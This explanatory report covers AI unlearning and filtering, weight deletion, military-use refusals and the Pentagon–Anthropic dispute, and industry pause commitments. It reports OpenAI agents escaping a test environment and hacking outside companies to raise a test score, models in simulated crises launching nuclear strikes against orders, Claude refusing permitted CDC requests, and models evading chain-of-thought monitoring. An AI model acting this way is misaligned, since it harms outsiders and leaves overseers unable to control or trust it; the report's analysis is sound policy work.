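Both methods seem to work until somebody retrains the model. RMU also lowered the model's general knowledge score by about 20 percentage points, while the newer method lowered it by less than one point. Much of the improvement came from an earlier technique that the team combined with its own. Without the team's addition, the score after retraining was 29.7%. The team tested only a limited set of attacks and warned developers against treating unlearning as a complete guarantee.

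A test of general knowledge can also miss damage to permitted knowledge closely related to what was removed. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (Ataee and Triantafillou, 2026) compared 12 unlearning methods on four models with 3 to 32 billion weights. It measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting a text. Applying RMU to Llama-3.1-8B raised perplexity about ten-thousandfold on hazardous biology and hacking texts and about a hundredfold on permitted texts from the same two fields, but did not change it on general text. A developer could therefore remove dangerous biology, see no drop in general scores, and release a model that had become much less useful to biologists.

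Ataee and Triantafillou also found that methods with similar forgetting scores could change a model in very different ways. Some affected related knowledge at least as much as the knowledge they were meant to remove. An outsider who sees only that a model fails a test therefore can't tell whether the developer has removed the knowledge or hidden it.

### How a removed ability can return

A model may regain an ability without anyone trying to restore it. Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered three-billion-parameter model on measurements of mutations in non-viral proteins, which the filter had not excluded. Its predictions for viral proteins also improved, closing 63% of the gap to the original unfiltered model on one set of tests and 33% on another. Viral proteins follow the same chemistry as other proteins, so some of what a model learns about other proteins also applies to viral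 ones.

Ordinary fine-tuning can also undo suppression. When O'Brien and colleagues trained their models further on encyclopedia articles unrelated to biological threats, a safeguard they had added after the original training quickly stopped working, but the filtered models still lacked the knowledge that filtering had kept out. A hospital or law firm that adapts an open-weight model to its own documents could weaken such a safeguard by accident.

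Capable models may also learn from very little material. GPT-2's developers trained it on English web pages, but it picked up some basic French from the few French phrases in them. Rathi and Radford warn that filtering may stop becoming more effective as models grow if very large models can learn a dangerous skill from the few samples a filter misses. No experiment has settled this for the largest models.

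O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works best on precise knowledge that appears in a small share of documents. It has worked poorly on general tendencies such as producing toxic text. Hacking is probably hard to filter out, because finding a flaw in a program requires much the same understanding of code as fixing it. A developer could remove articles about known attacks, but removing everything that helps a model understand software would ruin its ability to program.

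Finally, a model can use information in its prompt that it never learned in training. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models did well on questions about biological threats when given a passage containing the answer. An AI agent with a search tool can look for such passages itself. Adding a second safeguard after training made the models worse at using the supplied text, but none of the combinations the team tested withstood every attack. This weakness matters less if a person could easily look up the knowledge without the model than if the model can combine many sources into a plan that its user could not have made.

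### Keeping the removed ability for some users

Some developers may want to remove an ability only from the version they sell. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, made this easy by adding small modules to the main network for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rarely used programming language. During training, texts on virology, for example, always changed the virology module but only sometimes changed the main network. Switching off a module removed most of the ability it held and left other abilities nearly intact.

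In models with 50 million to 5 billion weights, this worked nearly as well as training separate models on filtered data. Supporting five combinations of abilities took one training run instead of five. In a modest fine-tuning test, the removed abilities were about as hard to restore as after filtering, and much harder than after unlearning.

A developer could give virologists a model with a virology module and give everyone else the same model without it. This would be safer than relying on filters that block requests, because a user who got past the filters would still be using a model without the module. But the developer keeps the full model, so this is a form of withholding.

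### Why nobody can prove that weights are gone

Suppose a developer invites inspectors to watch it shred a drive containing a trillion-weight model, stored as a two-terabyte file. The inspectors could first compute a hash of the file to confirm that it was the right model, but this procedure would not show whether there were copies on other drives. Somebody could have copied the file in 27 minutes over a connection of ten gigabits per second.

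Deleting a model completely requires finding every copy of its weights. If there are 50 copies and inspectors have an independent 99% chance of finding each one, they have about a 61% chance (0.99⁵⁰) of finding them all.

In *The Closing Window* (August 2026), Barnett calls the verifiable deletion of model weights "an unsolved problem". Training itself creates many copies, because it runs instances of the model on different chips and saves numerous intermediate versions. Tamper-proof training records would help, but somebody might still extract the weights from the hardware. The developer is best placed to do this, and it is also the party whose honesty the inspectors are trying to check. A hidden copy would be easy to use, since a model that took 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train can run on a few.

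Barnett concludes that governments should prevent the training of catastrophically dangerous models instead of relying on deleting them later. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours an international halt to advanced AI development, so his conclusion fits his employer's position. However, accounting for every copy of a model is difficult whether or not he is right about the danger.

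Inspectors of South Africa's dismantled nuclear programme could compare its remaining uranium with production records, but deleted weights leave no comparable material to measure. Inspectors would have to rely on indirect evidence. They could monitor the chips that could run a hidden copy, or use interviews and whistleblower programmes, which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends for checking many kinds of claim.

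### What deletion achieves

Deleting a model's weights has value even if nobody can verify that the developer did it. Thieves cannot steal weights that no longer exist, and a later chief executive cannot suddenly decide to use them. The developer would have to train the model again, which takes months and requires many people to cooperate. That leaves time for staff to object or a government to intervene.

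This protection weakens as training becomes cheaper. Barnett cites estimates that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If a deleted model had cost $1 billion in computing, a replacement two years later would cost about $110 million at the slow rate and less than $300,000 at the fast one. The fast rate may not last, but even the slow one makes rebuilding affordable to many more companies. A developer that wants deletion to last would also have to destroy the training data, the code, and any smaller models it had trained on the deleted model's answers. Its staff would still have their know-how.

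In November 2021, Meta announced that it would shut down the Facebook system that recognised people in photos and delete the face templates of more than a billion users. A template is a set of numbers computed from pictures of someone's face, which software can compare with a new picture. Meta cited public concern and unclear regulation, but its motives were probably mixed, because it had also agreed to pay $650 million to settle an Illinois lawsuit over the same feature.

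Meta kept the software that had produced the templates, and its users' photos stayed on Facebook, so it could have rebuilt much of the collection without developing new technology. In October 2024 it announced tests of face recognition to detect scam advertisements that use celebrities' faces and to help people regain access to locked accounts. These uses were much narrower, and Meta said it would delete the face data after each comparison. Face recognition had returned within three years, but the decision had still ended the old system, which had identified people in users' photos for years.

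The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has ordered companies to destroy models as well as data. Its 2019 order against Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had harvested data from Facebook users, required the company to destroy algorithms derived from that data. In 2021 the FTC ordered Everalbum, the maker of a photo storage app, to delete the face recognition models it had developed with its users' photos. The FTC alleged that Everalbum had misled users about face recognition and had kept the photos of people who closed their accounts. A 2022 settlement required the weight-loss company WW, formerly Weight Watchers, to destroy algorithms built on data collected from children without their parents' consent.

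These deletions were compelled, but they show that a government can make a company give up a trained model without first solving the problem of hidden copies. Everalbum had to confirm the deletion in writing, with penalties for lying. Such a requirement gives a company a reason to comply and gives its employees a violation to report if it doesn't, but it doesn't prove that every copy is gone.

By the time the FTC announced the settlement, Everalbum had closed its app and was selling face recognition as Paravision. Paravision said that its latest model, released a few months earlier, used none of the app users' data. The company had to delete the models it had built on users' photos, but it had replaced them before the order took effect.

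## Refusing military uses of AI

Refusing certain uses of a model, unlike deleting it, leaves its abilities intact, so the refusal depends on controlling what people ask the model to do. Google promised in 2018 not to build AI for weapons and dropped the promise in 2025. Anthropic insisted on two limits on how the US military could use its Claude model, and in 2026 the Pentagon excluded the company from its supply chain.

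### Google's pledge on weapons

Google made its pledge under pressure from its own staff. It had developed AI to analyse drone footage for a US military programme called Project Maven. Thousands of employees signed a petition in April 2018 asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the work, and dozens resigned the next month, as Kelleher reported in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (2018). Google said it would not renew the contract, and in June Pichai published a set of AI principles.

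In these principles, Google listed four kinds of application that it would not pursue. It ruled out weapons and other technologies "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to ...", surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms, and technologies whose purpose conflicted with international law and human rights. It also ruled out technologies likely to cause overall harm, except where it judged the benefits to be much greater than the risks. Google added that the list might evolve.

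Google gave up little beyond Maven by making the pledge. According to *Google rules out using artificial intelligence for weapons*, Pichai wrote that the company would keep working with the military in areas such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue. The words "principal purpose" also left room for general-purpose tools. Software that finds people in drone footage can guide a rescue team or a missile, so the pledge might not have excluded Maven itself. Other contractors, including the data company Palantir, continued the project.

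In February 2025, Google removed its 2018 list of things it would not build. The Star's *Google drops pledge not to use artificial intelligence for weapons* (2025) quotes the replacement, in which Google promises "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" to keep its work in line with users' goals, social responsibility, international law and human rights. Google could follow all of these procedures and still work on weapons.

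Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, gave the reasons in a blog post. They described a global competition for leadership in AI, according to Fortune (2025), and argued that democracies should win it and that companies and governments with democratic values should work together. AFP noted in a report in Fortune (2025) that Pichai had attended President Trump's inauguration a few weeks earlier. In 2017, before Google made the pledge, China had already announced its plan to lead the world in AI, so competition cannot fully explain the timing.

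Nobody outside Google could hold it to the promise, which was a page on its own website. Anthropic's limits were in its contracts.

### Anthropic's two limits

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts the history of the dispute. American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms allowed military users to conduct offensive cyber operations and analyse foreign intelligence, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

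In autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given how grave a mistake could be. He also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. A better model might remove the objection about reliability but would strengthen the one about surveillance.

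The phrase "all lawful uses" mattered because no US law bans autonomous weapons. Pentagon policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but the Pentagon can change its own policy.

On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without the limits. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk or compel it to comply under the Defense Production Act, which gives the government power over private industry for national defence. Amodei refused. On February 27 Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced the supply-chain risk designation and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with Anthropic.

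Anthropic's refusal to sign was voluntary restraint, unlike its withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that June. The company could have signed and stood to gain from it, and the government was pushing it to sign.

### The government's argument

A military that builds its planning and intelligence work around one model depends on whoever trains that model. Each new version of Claude replaces the old one, and Anthropic decides what the new version will refuse to do. The military can test each version first, but no tests cover everything that happens in a war, and a refusal during an operation could lead to deaths. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that two appeals judges raised this worry at a hearing in May. One of them, Neomi Rao, called the technology "a fundamental black box".

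The Pentagon could point to some incidents. In 2025 Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, though the agency was using the commercial version and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. Later, an Anthropic executive questioned the use of Claude in a military operation while talking to a software vendor. Before the designation, Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic didn't object to that use. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said Anthropic had wanted the Pentagon to call it in real time whenever it needed an exception to one of the two limits. A commander under attack can't wait for a company to approve a request, though Anthropic may have meant this as a concession.

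Refusing military uses also raises the question of who should decide them, since voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, objected to a vendor that "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology". Joel Thayer is a senior fellow at the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports Trump's agenda, but the objection doesn't depend on who is president. A company with such control could weaken a war effort simply because its executives disagreed with the war.

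All this gives the Pentagon a good reason to buy from another supplier, and Anthropic never disputed its right to do so. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) states that the department may choose its contractors and negotiate its terms, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch. The designation went further by restricting what other companies could use in their work for the Pentagon.

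A memo by Michael, part of the government's case, wrongly warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during combat. Anthropic presented evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the military has it. The remaining danger is in the next version. The Pentagon can decline to install it, but would then have to rely on an ageing model while its adversaries' models improved.

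The government's behaviour also fitted poorly with a fear of sabotage. Hegseth threatened to treat Claude as essential to national security only days before he declared it a danger. On March 4, a day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a contract. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) cites a CNBC report that the military used Anthropic's models in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed. That use also supports the government, since it suggests that the Pentagon already found Claude hard to do without.

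### Two court rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two statutes. Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled first. A panel of the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, then ruled 2–1 in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

| | U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, August 27 | D.C. Circuit, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
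| Whom the statute covers | An "adversary" who may sabotage or "subvert" a system | "Any person" who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Whether Anthropic was such a risk | No, since nothing suggested that it would sabotage its model | Yes, since it trains Claude to refuse certain tasks |
| Why the government acted | To punish Anthropic for criticising it | Because Anthropic rejected a contract term |
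| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation upheld |

The rulings are compatible on the meaning of the statutes. The appeals judges did not doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), but held that the statute before them depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The courts disagreed about the government's motive. The appeals court noted that the Pentagon had tolerated years of public advocacy by Anthropic and broke with it only over the contract, while Lin cited Hegseth's attack on the company's "arrogance". The contract dispute explains why the Pentagon stopped buying Claude, but not why Hegseth told contractors to cut even their non-military ties with Anthropic.

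Judge Karen Henderson dissented from the September ruling, arguing that "manipulate", which follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce" in the statute, covers only hostile or deceptive acts. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* warns that under the majority's reading the government could designate any software company that can push an update or cut off a customer who doesn't pay.

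On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the panel had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that reaches every government contractor, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. The administration opposed the request on November 18, Foretek reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026). As of November 20, the court had not decided. Morse (2026) thought the full court would probably agree, because it had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). For now, the Pentagon can continue to remove Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in defence work. The September ruling does not affect other agencies.

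Anthropic says the blacklisting has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. It could afford this, since it went public on November 19 at a valuation of almost $2 trillion. A small company that depended on defence contracts might not have survived the same refusal.

### Enforcing a limit on a general-purpose model

The same model can plan a delivery route for a supermarket or an artillery unit. A developer that wants to allow one use and refuse the other can write the limit into a contract, train the model to refuse, or monitor requests and block some of them. On the military's systems, Anthropic had only the contract. It could not see the military's requests to Claude or the risk scores a monitoring tool gave them, so it would have learned that the Pentagon had broken the terms only through a leak.

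Training the model to refuse would give a firmer guarantee than a contract, which requires the supplier to trust its customer. But the appeals court treated such training as manipulation, and its ruling gives the Pentagon grounds to exclude a supplier that uses it.

A user can get around even a well-trained refusal by splitting a forbidden task into harmless parts. A model might refuse to choose and attack a target but agree to label the vehicles in a photograph, and other software could then use the labels to aim. The problem is worse with open-weight models. Reuters reported in 2024 that researchers linked to the Chinese military had adapted a version of Meta's Llama, although its licence prohibited military use. Because civilian and military uses overlap, it is also hard for states to check one another's promises.

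### When other suppliers will sell

Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other vendors that had never raised such concerns. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. Anthropic's refusal therefore limited its own involvement in certain work more than it limited the military's ability to do that work.

The refusal did have some effect. The Pentagon had to spend time and money replacing a model that its contractors had built into their products. The dispute also drew attention to the terms on which other companies sold. OpenAI said in July that its Pentagon contracts do not allow mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons or high-stakes automated decisions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

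On paper, the Pentagon accepted from OpenAI much of what it had punished Anthropic for demanding. OpenAI's limits restrict the military only to the extent that they forbid things that law and Pentagon policy would otherwise permit. Amodei thought, at least at first, that they did not, and in an internal memo in February he called the safeguards in OpenAI's deal "safety theater". OpenAI was also more deferential about who decides, writing that companies should help to inform such decisions and "not make them alone". Michael said in November that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, which is much broader than the two limits in the court record.

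As with the release of open-weight models, one willing supplier with a good enough model can defeat a refusal by all the others. Joint refusal would be more effective, and some staff might support it, since employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief on Anthropic's side. But if every leading American developer refused, the Pentagon could still adapt an open-weight model that was some months behind, or carry out Hegseth's threat to compel supply. Suppliers can make a military use slower, more expensive and less reliable, but to rule it out, a state has to bind its own armed forces by law. A contract for "all lawful uses" would then no longer cover that use.

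### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a person approving each strike. Whoever launches it may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that many military drones are not autonomous, because a remote pilot makes the decisions, and that some autonomous weapons do not use AI.

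States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Supporters of a new protocol argue that commanders cannot reliably protect civilians if they cannot predict a weapon's strikes, and that it is unclear who would be held responsible for a mistake. The United States has long replied that the existing laws of war apply to these weapons. This is true, but those laws do not specify how much control a person must keep.

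The convention works by consensus, so a single state can block a decision. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) blames this rule for years of stalemate. By November 2026 a group of government experts had nevertheless settled on elements of a possible agreement, but they left open whether it would be binding. In October, 163 states had called for negotiations through a committee of the UN General Assembly. Human Rights Watch and its allies wanted a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol.

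The conference in Geneva ended early on November 21 with a weaker decision. The expert group has two years to develop an agreement and recommend whether it should be binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). The United States and Russia had opposed binding rules. Some delegations also objected to the word "negotiate", so the conference used "develop" instead (Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*).

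The treaty's supporters gave up a firm mandate and lost a year. The United States and Russia conceded only that the talks could move on to a text, and the consensus rule still lets them stop that text from becoming binding. No state gave up a weapon or promised to pause its development. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the decision a "significant achievement" because a binding treaty remains possible. The Red Cross called it a missed opportunity. The treaty the Red Cross wants would prohibit only unpredictable weapons and those that target people, and would restrict the rest, so a system that shoots down incoming missiles could probably stay in service.

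### Human control of nuclear weapons

China and the United States have agreed on one narrower limit, that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed this when they met in Lima, Peru, on November 16, 2024. Their agreement is a political statement, with no treaty, definitions or inspections.

The United States gave up nothing new, because it had already promised in its 2022 review of nuclear policy to keep a human involved in any decision to use nuclear weapons. China had not publicly made this commitment before, though there is no sign that it had planned to let a machine decide. Few leaders would want to hand over that power, so the promise requires little sacrifice and is probably easy to keep.

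The United States and China can still use AI in everything that leads up to a decision to launch nuclear weapons. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a US programme that uses AI to gather and analyse information for commanders and is also supposed to integrate nuclear command and communications. It also cites experiments in which language models played national leaders in simulated crises. All five models in one study tended to escalate, and in another, newer models sometimes launched nuclear strikes against orders. Nobody proposes to give such models launch authority, but a president with a few minutes to respond to a warning may have little information besides an AI system's assessment, and Biden and Xi set no limit on AI's role in that assessment.

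## Promises to stop development while rivals continue

A threshold commitment is a promise to stop training or releasing models once they reach a stated level of capability or risk, until specified safeguards exist. Keeping one could hurt a developer more than losing the Pentagon as a customer, because a developer that stops training may fall behind in every market. Anthropic made such a promise in 2023 and withdrew the unconditional version in February 2026. Within months, it was asking its rivals to slow down with it.

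### What would make a developer stop

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a framework that ties safeguards to dangerous capabilities. The table compares how they treat AI that speeds up AI research, because a developer whose models help improve their successors could reach every other dangerous capability sooner. It uses the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework.

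| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Models could replace all its researchers at a competitive cost, or AI doubles the pace of progress | A model outperforms research scientists, or a generation of progress takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | AI has substantially sped up progress, or could replace any of its AI research teams at similar cost |
| Consequence | More security, monitoring and reporting | A halt in development until OpenAI has defined adequate safeguards | A safety review before release or large-scale internal use |
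| Who decides | The chief executive and a responsible scaling officer, in some cases with the board and a trust | The chief executive or a delegate, whom the board can overrule | Internal governance councils |
| If a rival goes ahead | Anthropic may continue | OpenAI may relax its requirements, on conditions | Google may decline to adopt measures that others have not adopted |

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), progress has doubled if one year brings what would otherwise have taken two. If more computing and better methods together make training effectively nine times larger in a normal year, a doubled year would make it 81 times larger, because the gains multiply. Anthropic must also find it plausible that automation, not just extra staff or chips, caused much of the difference.

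The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer, who is in charge of the policy, decide whether a risk is acceptable. If they rely heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose the same risk anyway, they also need approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of the directors.

Anthropic still promises to delay development in some circumstances. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a model past the research threshold, it will wait until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that case, it will wait until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs. Both promises depend on what Anthropic knows about other companies' secret work, and it may continue when the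 evidence is unclear. The second promise also doesn't apply if even one competitor with such a model can't make the case.

OpenAI may relax its requirements if it confirms that another developer has released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. It would have to announce the change and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Even when no rival has released such a model, reaching OpenAI's highest risk level does not necessarily prevent a release. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, noted that OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September despite its "critical" rating for cyber risk. The 2025 framework requires a halt only until OpenAI has defined safeguards for that level, so OpenAI decides when the halt ends.

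### How Anthropic's promise to pause changed

Anthropic's original policy required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. The commitment applied regardless of what other developers did.

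Anthropic loosened the conditions of its promise before dropping it. In October 2024 it stopped relying on tests fixed in advance and instead required its staff to argue that a model was far enough from each threshold. Anthropic pointed out that fixed tests can miss new dangers or indicate danger too early, but it is harder to explain away a failed test than to write a persuasive argument. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automated research. It added that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it liked.

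Version 3.0 followed two weeks later and divided the old commitments into plans that Anthropic would carry out alone and recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic said it could not commit to following unilaterally. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others went on without strong safeguards, the least careful would set the pace, and the world could end up less safe. It acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen. In version 3.1, in April, Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate, as it would have been without any policy.

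Supporters and critics disagreed about how much Anthropic had promised. An employee who defended the change in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, pointed out that the policy had always allowed Anthropic to revise key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The employee accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to its commitments. One commenter on the post replied that Anthropic staff had said exactly this more than a dozen times and had invited outsiders to hold the company to it.

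In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz gave Anthropic credit for announcing the change before breaking the promise in practice. He thought that people had relied on the promise and that withdrawing it would make later coordination harder, both between companies and with governments. This matters a great deal because from June onwards Anthropic was proposing that competitors trust one another to stop.

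### Calls for a joint slowdown

On June 4, 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark and Marina Favaro, who leads the company's research institute, argued that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause the development of the most advanced AI. They worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train their own successors. Quartz reported that Claude was already writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic added to its software. In a survey of 130 employees, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with AI as without it.

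Clark and Favaro wanted several leading developers in several countries to stop under the same conditions, with each able to check on the others. They did not propose that Anthropic stop alone, which they thought would only change who was in the lead. They admitted that training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos" and that a developer who secretly continued could take the lead.

Critics pointed out that Anthropic gave up nothing by making the proposal. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) observes that the company had filed for a stock market listing three days before the proposal and released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 five days after it. Gary Marcus, a prominent AI critic, called it an option that Anthropic did not plan to take, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic Says AI Can Build Itself, Asks Rivals to Slow Down*. Futurism's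 *Anthropic Scared, Calls for Global Freeze on AI Advances* added that a halt at that moment would have cemented Anthropic's dominance. These are good reasons to doubt the company's motives, but they do not show that its description of the danger was wrong.

In July, more than 1,200 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta signed the petition "Pacing the Frontier", which urged the US government to back an international framework that could slow AI development. They wrote that competitive pressure prevented any company from slowing down alone. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, OpenAI helped to shape the petition's wording.

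OpenAI paused some of its training that summer. On July 21 it revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a closed test environment and broken into the systems of at least two outside companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were trying to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced the company to pause training. The pause was voluntary, but OpenAI was responding to an accident rather than following a threshold it had set in advance.

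Jakub Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, promised in *An Alien Mind* on September 6 that OpenAI would hold back further scaling on its own "as needed". He wrote that no developer had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. OpenAI had mainly checked on its models by reading their chain of thought, the reasoning they write out before they answer. He warned that this was becoming less reliable, partly because models were getting better at controlling what they wrote and partly because they could do more without writing anything. He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety requirements.

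Pachocki said the strongest reason to keep training much smarter models quickly is that people will need them to defend against other AI. Kahn called this circular because it makes more powerful AI the remedy for powerful AI. A developer could avoid this by training only the models that defenders need and then stopping, but Pachocki did not explain how anyone would know when to stop.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, asked for a government power to block the release of dangerous models, much as regulators can ground an unsafe aircraft. He thought it was too early for anything stricter. By September 12, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wanted companies to slow the improvement of their models. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company, that developers in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate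 of progress, and that governments then seek an agreement with authoritarian states.

Anthropic adopted only the evaluators on its own, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Elon Musk endorsed the call to slow down but thought that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new abilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding them would not reduce the danger inside the companies.

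### The White House Accord and the case against slowing down

On September 29, the day after OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the four layers of control the accord calls for: monitoring of models during training and use, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board.

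The accord sets no threshold at which anyone must stop and creates no legal duty, though Trump called it morally binding. Better monitoring might reveal a reason to pause, but each company would still decide for itself whether to do so. Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei signed the accord and called it "a start".

Trump objects to broad restrictions partly because of what a slowdown would give up. He expects AI to surpass the Industrial Revolution, sees American dominance in it as central to his legacy, and has vowed not to stifle it. The losses from delay could be large even on Amodei's view. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his own father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If he is right, many people would die during a one-year delay who could otherwise have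 been cured.

About 40% of the US stock market depends on expectations about AI, according to Axios, so a sudden halt could hurt people who have never used AI. American officials and developers also fear that China would take the lead if the United States slowed down alone.

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, distrusts AI companies that ask for limits. He told Anthropic that it had compared AI to nuclear weapons and then raced ahead anyway, and said "you want the government to save us from... you". He suspects that Anthropic wants rules that would suppress cheaper open-source competitors. Strict rules often favour large companies that can afford to comply, but Anthropic's proposal would also stop Anthropic's own development.

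Jensen Huang is the chief executive of Nvidia, which would sell fewer chips if AI development slowed. He said at the signing that trust and innovation do not conflict, because "safety is how trust is earned". On this view, a company has a commercial reason to make its products safe, and nobody needs to slow it down. That incentive works well for faults that customers notice, but less well for harm to outsiders such as Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents attacked before OpenAI had sold anyone the model.

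Other sceptics thought the danger was remote. Marcus said in June that Anthropic had shown only faster coding, entirely under human control. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, argued that physical constraints limit how fast AI can improve itself. Marcus's objection has become harder to defend since November, when METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimated how much faster AI was improving at Anthropic.

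### Anthropic reaches its own threshold

On November 10 Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for automated research. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), it based this on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in existing models. The day before, it had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. The statements are compatible because the policy allows Anthropic to count an expected doubling of progress as well as an observed one.

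METR had reviewed the evidence for an earlier period and calculated from Anthropic's unpublished figures that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, just short of the required 2. It thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by July 15, though most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking it had not. It matters who does the measuring when such a small difference decides whether a company has crossed a threshold. Outsiders cannot properly check the November decision because Anthropic has redacted some of its forecasts.

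Until February, Anthropic's policy required the company to pause if it crossed a threshold without the specified safeguards. Under the present policy, it plans to keep central records of all its critical AI development, use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by staff or models, invest in ambitious security research and publish reports that outsiders review. It said it was still evaluating the implications of meeting the threshold.

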